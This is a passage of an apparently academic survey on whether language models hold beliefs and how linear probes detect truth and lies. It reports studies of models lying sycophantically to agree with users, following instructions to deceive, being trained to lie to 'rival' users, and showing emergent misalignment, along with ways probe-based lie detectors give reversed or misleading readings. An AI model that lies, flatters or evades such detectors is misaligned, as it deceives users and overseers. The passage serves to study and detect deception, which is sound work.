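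The models also wrote out their reasoning before every answer. If a model wrote that the risk was about 15% and then compared this figure with the threshold, part of the unity came from the text it had just produced. Each model also answered each prompt in a separate run, so it may have worked out the risk from scratch 16 times rather than retrieved a stored belief.

Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They see behavioural tests as a way to specify what researchers should look for inside a model. For example, a researcher could train a probe to predict a model's inferred z instead of a human label. Because that target would come from the model's own behaviour, this would partly address the objection that probes find only the categories researchers supply.

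### Whether the description is only useful to us

People say "My phone thinks we're in the car park" without believing that phones have thoughts. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan uses this example to show that the intentional stance can be a harmless shorthand for processes whose details don't matter to the speaker. Predictive success might likewise show only that it is convenient to talk as if a model had beliefs. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

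Interpretationists can reply that the phone does badly on their test. Its supposed thought predicts what the map will display and little else, while a capable model's degree of belief predicts estimates, bets and decisions. The harder part of the objection is that ease of prediction depends on who is predicting. Someone who could instantly calculate a model's outputs from its parameters would gain nothing by attributing beliefs to it. But the same would be true of someone who could predict people from the physics of their atoms, and few would conclude that people have no beliefs. The objection therefore succeeds only if something besides predictable behaviour makes human beliefs real.

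One proposal is that a belief is a state that is supposed to be true. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, compare believing that one is the head chef at a French restaurant with imagining it. If one is not the head chef, something is wrong with the belief but not with the imagining. They argue that pre-training holds a model's internal states to a different standard, because it selects them for predicting text. A false picture of the world would be no defect if it predicted the text better. So a base model might represent the world without having beliefs.

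Hofweber and colleagues think that post-training can give an assistant beliefs that its base model lacked. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. But raters can reward only what they take to be true, so by the same argument, those states might be for gaining raters' acceptance instead. The argument also makes belief depend on a model's history. Two models with identical parameters and behaviour could differ in whether they have beliefs, which an interpretationist would find absurd.

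*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats the ordinary practice of attributing beliefs as a reason to attribute them to language models, though further evidence could overturn this reason. The reason applies only to states such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, and only if we understand them in an undemanding way.

### Playing a character

A model's behaviour might also be coherent because it is playing a coherent character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot's underlying model as a simulator that can produce any number of characters. A character may appear to have beliefs, but in their view the simulator has none, and there is no true voice behind its characters.

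They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think that the chatbot similarly maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation continues, rather than settling on one.

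The example shows that a chatbot can appear to have a settled view when it has none. It doesn't show that this is always so, because the chatbot has to invent the secret object in the game, and nothing in its training favours a teapot over a bicycle. Its training strongly favours Paris as the capital of France, so regenerating that answer will rarely change it. Smolin and Wilder's 16 separate runs are similar to repeated regeneration, and capable models' answers largely agreed.

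Shanahan and colleagues also discuss a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, which gives France as the champions. A person who gave this answer might sincerely believe it. They say the model instead gives it because it is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. An interpretationist would say that the reason doesn't matter if attributing the belief predicts the model's other answers, such as which team is defending the title, as well as it would predict a person's.

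The disagreement is narrower than it looks. The role-play paper concentrates on base models, before post-training has made one character the default. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reductionist reading of his earlier paper. He says that belief is closely tied to behaviour, and that the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as systems built on language models become more sophisticated. Interpretationists can also accept that the simulator has no beliefs and attribute them to the character instead.

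### Which entity has the belief

The same model can write as a careful doctor in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in another, so no single set of beliefs predicts everything it does. Philosophers have therefore proposed narrower candidates than the whole model for what holds the beliefs, and Beckmann and Butlin compare them.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The parameters and architecture, across all conversations | Behaves very differently from one conversation to another |
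| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | One conversation can move between servers, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Its character can change partway through |
| Thread | A conversation's continuing memory, even if the model changes | A change of model replaces the internal states |
| Persona | A stable character, within one conversation or across many | A new persona can inherit the internal states of the previous one |

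The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours threads as the holders of "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense. Beckmann and Butlin object that when a service switches models during a conversation, the new model receives only the words. They cite an experiment in which Claude, asked to rhyme with "grab it", wrote a line ending in "rabbit". An internal representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. If another model had taken over after the first two words, it might have planned a different ending. The objection matters most to representationalists. If the new model behaved as the old one would have, an interpretationist could say that the same believer had continued.

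Others doubt that anything that could hold beliefs lasts even that long. Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the shared parameters connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on internal states from earlier in the conversation. In a small experiment, they took a conversation that had led Qwen3-32B to claim to be conscious and altered the stored states from its own earlier replies without changing the text. They asked the model who it was ten times under each condition. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original states and a "language model" with the altered ones. So the model's account of itself depended on more than the transcript, at least in this case.

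Smolin and Wilder measured how far beliefs belong to the model or to a single run of it. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning, then sampled five probability estimates after each. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict those given after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same piece. The model's parameters seem to determine part of a belief, and the reasoning in a particular run seems to determine the rest.

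When a virtual instance changes character, interpretationists can predict its behaviour better by attributing beliefs to personas. But if they attributed beliefs to a separate believer for every prompt, those beliefs would not help predict the response to the next prompt. Beckmann and Butlin therefore reserve "persona" for stable characters recognisable across contexts, and treat many of the parts a model plays as shallower roles. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's predictive test but warns that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

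Whether a statement counts as a lie also depends on whom we treat as the believer. When a model playing a conspiracy theorist says the Moon landing was staged, the claim is sincere if we attribute beliefs to the conspiracy theorist, but not if we attribute them to the default assistant.

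## Whether failure to transfer between tasks rules out a general signal

The argument for several truth signals is that probes trained on different tasks fail on each other's tasks, or their directions lie nearly at right angles, so the model has no truth signal common to those tasks. Ying and colleagues think this inference is flawed, because a general direction may exist even if training on one task doesn't find it. A probe learns whatever separates the true and false examples it receives. When those examples all come from one task, cues specific to it may separate them as effectively as a general signal. Good transfer doesn't rule out task-specific signals either, since a probe can work on every task without using them.

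The early failures on negated sentences fit this explanation, since another direction worked for both affirmative and negated sentences. It less obviously covers tasks as different as stating facts and lying to please a user.

Transfer can also fail because the activations contain little truth signal to find. Poulis and colleagues attribute failures on their harder tasks to activations in which true and false statements remain heavily mixed. If so, a better probe direction would bring only limited improvement.

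### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues propose an alternative, the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that a model has truth directions at every level of generality. Some work for all kinds of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of these directions.

They tested this mainly on the assistant version of Llama-3.3-70B, using seven datasets:

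| Dataset | Example or set-up |
|---|---|
| Definitional truth | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical truth | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical truth | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional truth | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical truth | A described action, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" |
| Sycophantic lying | The model abandons its own answer to agree with a user |
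| Expectation-inverted lying | A prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie |

To collect the sycophantic lies, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context, then asked again as an invented expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who proposed an answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. They paired each switch with a case in which the same expert proposed the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

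Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked well on the others, and one trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying.

The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the truth types, well below chance. This score doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes models in which one probe could still recover a secret bit perfectly from the activations, while another probe gave the opposite value.

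Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. They concluded that a general direction exists and that training on single domains had failed to find it.

### Finding directions by removing them

Training on everything looks only for directions that work everywhere. To find the more specialised ones, Ying and colleagues used a method called iterative nullspace projection, which alternates between training a probe and deleting what it found:

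1. Train a probe on the activations and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation h by replacing h with h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat.

For example, if h is (2,1) and w is (0.6,0.8), then w·h is 2 and the new activation is (2,1) − (1.2,1.6) = (0.8,−0.6). Its score along w is zero, so each new probe has to use a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

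They first trained on all domains together and found five directions that each worked broadly. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. After removing more than a dozen shared directions, they repeated the procedure on each domain separately. The resulting directions were accurate on their own domain but mostly close to chance on the others.

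So a model can contain narrow truth directions even when ordinary probes transfer almost perfectly between the same domains. But some of these directions may reflect quirks of the data. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the true and false statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced misleading cues.

The number of directions that probes find is also a poor guide to the number of signals. Suppose activations average (1,1) for true statements and (−1,−1) for false ones, a single shift along (1,1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate can tell them apart. If that coordinate is removed, the averages still differ in the second, so another probe at right angles to the first works too.

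Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that were neither fully general nor specific to one truth type. They used a method called LEACE to erase one truth type at a time. LEACE gives that type's true and false statements the same average activation, while otherwise changing the activations as little as possible, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart. They applied the same change to the activations for every domain, retrained all the probes and again tested each one on the other domains.

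Performance on the erased truth type fell to chance, as expected. Probes for the other types still worked on their own data, but many now transferred to some types and not to others. This suggests that the types partly overlap, because erasing one type would have erased them all if they relied only on a single shared direction, and would have left transfer between the others unchanged if their directions were entirely separate. In a simplified model of shared directions that Ying and colleagues fitted to these results, most of the transfer came from directions shared by three to six types.

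### Why directions at right angles can agree

The other half of the disputed inference concerns geometry. Azizian and colleagues found mostly low cosine similarities between probes for different tasks, and Armstrong and colleagues found some close to zero. The ordinary cosine weights every dimension of the activation space equally. But activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weight along a direction with little variation barely affects its scores.

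Take two probes with weights (1,1) and (1,−1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are at right angles and their cosine is 0. Now suppose that, across the statements tested, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives

weighted cosine = (4 × 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 × (−1)) / (√4.01 × √4.01) = 3.99/4.01 ≈ 0.995

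One probe adds the second number and the other subtracts it, but it is so small that they rank the statements almost identically.

In general, the numbers in an activation are correlated, so Ying and colleagues weight by the full covariance matrix Σ, which records how every pair of numbers varies together:

weighted cosine = wₐᵀΣw_b / (√(wₐᵀΣwₐ) × √(w_bᵀΣw_b))

wₐ and w_b are the two probes, and Σ is computed from the data on which one of them is tested. This quantity, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data.

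Weighting the cosine matters in Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs whose probes transferred almost perfectly. Across all pairs, the ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.56), and the weighted cosine accounted for 98%.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the two groups are equally large and the test domain's own probe separates them very well, then

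AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and weighted cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When s is 0, the AUROC is 0.5 and the weighted cosine is 0. When s is 1, they are about 0.76 and 0.45, and when s is 2, about 0.92 and 0.71. These points lie almost on a straight line. The relationship is weaker for difference-of-means directions, where R² falls to 0.79. It also holds for probes that classify text by the gender of its author or subject, so it says nothing special about truth.

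This weakens the geometric argument for separate signals, because a probe can transfer extremely well even when the ordinary cosine is near zero. But the weighted cosine isn't independent evidence for a general signal. Computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, and the result mostly reflects how well the old probe works there. It would probably also be low where Azizian and colleagues found that transfer failed.

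### How post-training affects the result

Sycophantic lying is the hardest case for a general signal, and part of the difficulty seems to come from post-training. Ying and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions, using probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements. On sycophantic lying, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their respective assistant versions. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar pattern only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

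A base model and the assistant built from it share the same pre-training, so failed transfer in the assistant can't show that text prediction produced entirely separate signals. However, transfer to sycophancy was weak even in the base models. Ying and colleagues suggest that the greater separation between signals in assistants may help explain why they are more sycophantic than base models.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports evidence against this explanation. Training two small models against sycophancy reduced it by 93% and 46%, but changed the transfer between sycophancy and lying by less than 0.03. Behaviour can therefore change a lot while the relation between the signals barely changes.

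Pandey also found better transfer. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on plain true and false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the earlier failures partly to differences in prompt format, but the two studies also used different labels. Pandey trained probes to detect whether a user's proposed answer was wrong, which is close to ordinary factual truth, while Ying and colleagues trained theirs to detect whether the model had abandoned its own answer. The higher scores may show only that the models represent a false claim similarly whether or not a user endorses it.

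Pandey distinguishes between the attention heads that take part in a task and the directions they write into the activations, a distinction the argument from directions misses. In 12 models, between 40% and 87% of the heads that responded most to a user's false claim also responded most to false statements presented on their own. When the prompts concerned opinions with no factual answer, many of the same heads were active, but the direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. Tasks can therefore share many heads even when their directions differ.

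### What the steering results suggest

Even if a general direction exists, the model might not use it. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they subtracted the log-probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by about 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 0.07. These effects are small, since they change the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 5% and 7%.

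The domain-specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely, whereas the general direction made both right and wrong answers more likely, especially the wrong ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones, and that only the components affect the output. The sycophancy direction lowered the likelihood of the right answer relative to the wrong one even more than the general direction did. A sum that included it could therefore hurt performance on factual questions even if its other components helped.

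If the general direction is a sum of separate signals, it would be useful for detecting lies, but the model itself would not rely on it. This would also raise a doubt about the joint probe, because training the probe can produce such a sum.

### Can joint training fit anything?

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on every domain, using four fifths of the data at a time and testing on the remaining fifth. A probe that had only memorised its examples would score at chance on the new ones, so memorisation can't explain their result. This answers the crudest form of the objection that such a probe will find some direction that fits all the domains, whether or not they have anything in common.

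A better version of the objection survives that test. Suppose geography, logic and fiction have no truth signal in common. True and false statements differ only in the first number for geography, the second for logic and the third for fiction:

| Domain | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1,0,0) | (−1,0,0) |
| Logic | (0,1,0) | (0,−1,0) |
| Fiction | (0,0,1) | (0,0,−1) |

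A probe trained on geography learns (1,0,0). It gives every statement about logic or fiction a score of 0, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. A probe trained on all three domains learns (1,1,1), which gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1. It will also classify new statements from these domains correctly. The general view predicts that transfer will fail and joint training will then succeed, but entirely separate signals would produce the same pattern.

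The example doesn't fit the five truth types, whose probes already transferred to one another without joint training, but it is a serious possibility for the two kinds of lying. The expectation-inverted data make it more plausible. In those data a true statement counts as a lie, so a probe that followed the facts would score near 0. The joint probe scored well, so it must be either detecting something other than factual truth, such as whether a statement suits the role the model is playing, or combining different cues for different domains.

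### Controls that would help to decide

Researchers can check whether a probe's success comes from the activations or from the probe's own flexibility by training it on meaningless labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang developed this idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), for probes that identify properties of words such as their part of speech. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

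Later researchers questioned how well control tasks isolate the probe's own contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has one label in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation and may be too easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model's parameters were random, so a control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

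For whole sentences, the usual equivalent is to shuffle the labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for probes that sort a model's evidence for an answer into three states, and average accuracy fell to chance level, 33%. Ying and colleagues report no such control for their joint probe. Its accuracy would probably fall to chance too, since a probe trained on shuffled labels can't predict the labels of new sentences. That result would confirm that the joint probe reads real information, but the joint probe in the example with three unrelated domains would pass the same test.

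Leaving a whole domain out of training is more informative. In that example, training on geography and logic gives the direction (1,1,0), which scores every fictional statement 0. The direction should therefore fail on the missing domain if the signals are separate, and succeed if there is a general signal.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *The Confidence Manifold*, using collections of questions paired with right or wrong answers. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, the collection built around misconceptions, had average scores between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other collections. When the researchers trained probes on several collections and tested them on one they had left out, the averages rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five assistant models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.81. This rise is hard to explain if each collection has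 an entirely separate signal.

The same training barely helped three older GPT-2 models, which stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. Cho and colleagues can't tell whether size or post-training made the difference, because the GPT-2 models were smaller and also hadn't been trained as assistants. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets and also found useful transfer to unseen tasks. However, Azizian and colleagues found that training on six sets of questions left a clear gap on the seventh.

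None of these tests involved sycophancy. The closest evidence on it is the AUROC of about 0.6 for probes trained on other truth types in assistant models, which is little support for a general signal. A more direct test would also train the probes on other kinds of lying and leave out only sycophancy.

The held-out domain also has to differ in more than topic. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a lie probe between geography, science and history. But all three used the same template to make the model lie, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template. Bao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by showing that probes trained on plain statements also worked on summaries.

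Comparing probes with simpler baselines helps to check for cues of this kind. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54 on TruthfulQA, so their probes weren't just measuring length. Orgad and colleagues used a harder baseline, the model's confidence, and most of the apparent transfer didn't beat it. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that probes with random weights can be surprisingly accurate, and recommends comparing trained probes with them rather than with 50% accuracy. In its tests, trained probes still did better than random ones that happened to score well.

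A more targeted control for joint training would swap the labels "true" and "false" in some domains and retrain the probe. In the example with separate signals, swapping the labels in the logic domain would give the direction (1,−1,1), and the probe would work as well as before. If all three domains shared one direction and had no signals of their own, the swapped labels would contradict the others along that direction, and the probe would fail. Real models seem to have both shared and separate directions, so the size of the drop in accuracy would show how much the joint probe relies on what the domains share. Ying and colleagues report no such test, but their expectation-inverted data come close, because a prompt reverses which statements count as honest.

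## Whether the signal follows the facts, the speaker or the expected answer

The sentence "Paris is in France" fits the facts, its writer presumably believes it, and a model asked to mark it true or false is expected to answer "true". A probe trained on such sentences could have learned to detect any of these three things. Ying and colleagues used expectation-inverted lies to show that it matters which one the probe detects.

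To find out whether a probe tracks the facts, the speaker's opinion or the expected answer, researchers need text in which these three do not all agree. They have created such text by inventing characters who make systematic mistakes, by instructing models to lie or rewarding them for lying, and by asking models to speak as people from the past.

### A character who always makes the same mistake

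Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a fixed mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, Bob's mistake is to increase the first digit of the sum by one, so for him 37 + 15 = 62. A quirky model should therefore continue "37 + 15 = 62. Bob:" with "True" and "37 + 15 = 62. Alice:" with "False".

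Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's prompts, where the facts, the speaker's verdict and the model's output agree. They then tested them on Bob's prompts, using the examples on which the two characters disagree. On these examples, the AUROC is near 1 for a probe that follows the right answer and near 0 for one that follows Bob. The researchers measured how much of the gap each probe closed between a low reference score, from a probe trained to predict Bob's verdicts, and a high one, from a probe trained and tested on Alice's. The best method closed 89% of the gap.

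In a harder test, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method closed 75% of the gap between the average reference scores of 0.53 and 0.87, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.79.

In the middle layers, the probes usually kept following the right answer. In later layers they were less predictable, and some followed the model's output instead. The same training data can therefore produce a probe for the right answer or one for the answer the model is about to give, depending on the layer.

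The middle-layer result shows that the signal doesn't simply follow the output, but it may follow Alice rather than the facts. Alice is always right, so a probe for "what Alice would say" would do equally well. This is a serious possibility because, in the reverse experiment, probes trained to predict Bob's verdicts on Bob's prompts also failed to track the model's output when Alice's name replaced his. The activations seem to contain Bob's mistaken verdict even when the model is answering as Alice, much as Joshi and colleagues' small arithmetic models computed both a true and a false result. A quirky model may represent a verdict for each character without marking Alice's as the true one.

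Mallen and colleagues doubt that ordinary models do this for every character they can imitate, because the activations don't have room for so many separate sets of true-or-false judgments. A model trained on millions of writers would benefit more from one shared record of the facts plus some information about how each writer departs from it. The quirky models had only two characters to keep apart, so experiments on them can't show which arrangement larger models use.

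### What the surrounding text asserts

Earlier sentences often bear on whether a later one is true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how these earlier sentences affect truth probes. In one set of examples, the model was given text stating that it was looking at a picture, that the description "Four children are playing in some water" was correct or incorrect, and finally that the description "The children are wet" was correct. There was no picture, so the model could use only the text. The other set used school science questions, whose answers the model might already have learned. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning.

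When the science questions followed true premises, a logistic regression probe in the 7B Llama model gave right answers an average probability of 0.78 and wrong answers 0.24. When the text called the same premises incorrect, the averages moved to 0.59 and 0.41. The probe was trained on questions without premises, so its direction was sensitive to context even though it had not been fitted to context.

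When a text denies a premise, a model could accept the denial or rely on what it learned in training. If it relied entirely on its training, calling a true premise incorrect would make no difference. In OLMo's later layers, readings from the instruction-tuned version depended more on what the text asserted than readings from the base version did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

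A probe can follow the text in this way and still track truth, since a sensible reader also takes account of new information. The effect of irrelevant premises is harder to reconcile with tracking truth. When probes were trained on questions alone, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often changed their readings about as much as the relevant premise had. Training with premises present roughly halved this effect for the logistic regression probe but did not remove it. Random characters contain no information about the facts or anyone's opinion, so these probes partly measure something else.

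In the 13B model, Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" and measured the readings of the statements that followed. Readings fell by at most about ten percentage points for statements the premises supported, and rose for statements the premises contradicted. The position of one sentence along the direction therefore affects the position of the next.

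### Instructions to lie

An instruction to lie separates the facts from the expected answer more clearly. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark statements "True" or "False" under three instructions. One told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B marked 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B went from 98% to 16%. Other models followed the deceptive instruction less often, and Mistral-7B still gave the right answer 92% of the time when told to lie.

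Long and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each of three instructions. The probes predicted the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for, and all three sets did well. They take this as a sign that the model keeps its information about the facts when told to lie, and that the later layers only change which word it outputs. The result doesn't establish this, because a probe trained only on deceptive prompts could succeed by detecting the coming answer, without any information about the facts. These probes also read the last token before the answer, where the coming answer should be easiest to detect. A better test would apply the probe trained on honest prompts, unchanged, to the deceptive ones.

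Their second method used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average features under the honest and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under the honest and neutral instructions stayed almost the same. But each average covers a whole dataset, true and false statements together, so the comparison can't show whether the activations for true and false statements have swapped places. It can show only that activations differ with the instruction, which is unsurprising when one prompt contains the words "dishonest" and "incorrectly".

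### When the truth and the expected answer have the same labels

Jayabahu studied this problem with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | Secret | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

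With allies, the secret and the expected answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A truth probe trained on allies gets exactly the same labels as a probe for the expected answer, so the two probes are identical. With rivals, the labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the secret must have an AUROC of 1 − a for the expected answer. A score near 0 for the secret therefore means that the probe fails as a truth detector because it tracks the expected answer almost perfectly. It doesn't show whether the activations still contain the truth.

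Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals about a secret value, 0 or 1, until it did so on every test. Each round assigned new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the letter the model was about to produce. When the user was a rival, final-layer probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret, which means they ranked the two values almost completely backwards. Probes trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations. Mathematically, a rival user has an effect similar to that of "not" in a negated sentence.

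The comparison is uneven because the mixed probes had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. The prompt also stated the secret outright, so the probes may have picked up the prompt's wording rather than anything the model had worked out. In versions where the model had to infer the secret, no model lied reliably. Still, the experiment shows that a probe's reading can be reversed while the truth is still recoverable, so a reversed reading alone does not show that the truth is lost or hidden.

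Training a probe on allies doesn't always reverse it, either. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, and their ally-trained probes still followed the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. One of these models was a version of Llama-3.1-8B. In another version, trained with different settings until it lied consistently, the ally-trained probe was reversed, with an AUROC of 0.056. So whether the probe follows the truth depends on the particular model and can't be determined from the labels alone.

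Long and colleagues retrained a probe for every condition, and Jayabahu found a related problem with this method. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of the system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes retrained on ally conversations for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both classified every ally conversation correctly.

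Experiments on models trained to lie also rely on the assumption that the model takes what it says to be false. Cooney and colleagues found that this is often not true of existing models, which makes both successes and failures of lie detection on them hard to interpret. If training has changed what a model takes to be true, a probe that classifies its false output as true is classifying that output as the model does.

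### Disagreement without lying

Probes and outputs also disagree when nobody has told the model to lie. A model asked whether Sting is a police officer may give "yes" a probability of 0.70 while a probe on its activations rates "no" as more likely. Some researchers have compared such cases to deception. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked how often that comparison fits, using three sets of questions and two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

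They used the word "deception" only for cases where the probe gives the right answer with high confidence and the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, without meaning to imply intent. In other cases the model's answer is confident and wrong but the probe's is uncertain, so the probe adds little information to the output. A third possibility is that the probe and the model are each more accurate on different questions.

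Confident contradictions were rare in two of the three datasets and common only in CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors. On CREAK, GPT-J's answers were right 50% of the time and the probe's 71%, but on yes-or-no search questions the figures were 62% and 63%. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. On science questions, combining the probe with the model's answers raised accuracy to 90.5%, from 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the answers alone, so each contained information the other lacked.

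The comparison also favours the probes, which learn from thousands of labelled examples while the model answers without any. A probe may outperform a model only because of this training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

### Speaking as someone from the past

Historical characters held false beliefs, so researchers can use them to separate the speaker's opinion from the facts without inventing a mistake. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models adopt 15 personas, ten historical figures such as Darwin and five typical people of an era. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and compared them with 120 false statements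 on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Adopting the persona should affect a probe's scores for both sets alike if the probe follows the facts, but should move the scores for the believed statements towards "true" if it follows the speaker.

The probes learned from 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements and read the last token of each new one. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1:

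calibrated score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

If false statements average −4 and true ones average 6, a statement that scores −1 has a calibrated score of 0.3. An increase from −1 to −0.5 would shift the calibrated score by +0.05.

They tried several ways of producing a persona. The lightest methods were a prompt describing the character and a list of biographical questions and answers. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Character training, which was more extensive, started from a short description of the character's voice and outlook. It trained the model to prefer another model's in-character answers to its own, and then trained it on self-descriptions written as the character.

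For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in many unrelated situations after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. They tested those models on other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B. To test whether the model would keep asserting a claim when challenged, the researchers inserted the claim into its reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

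| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

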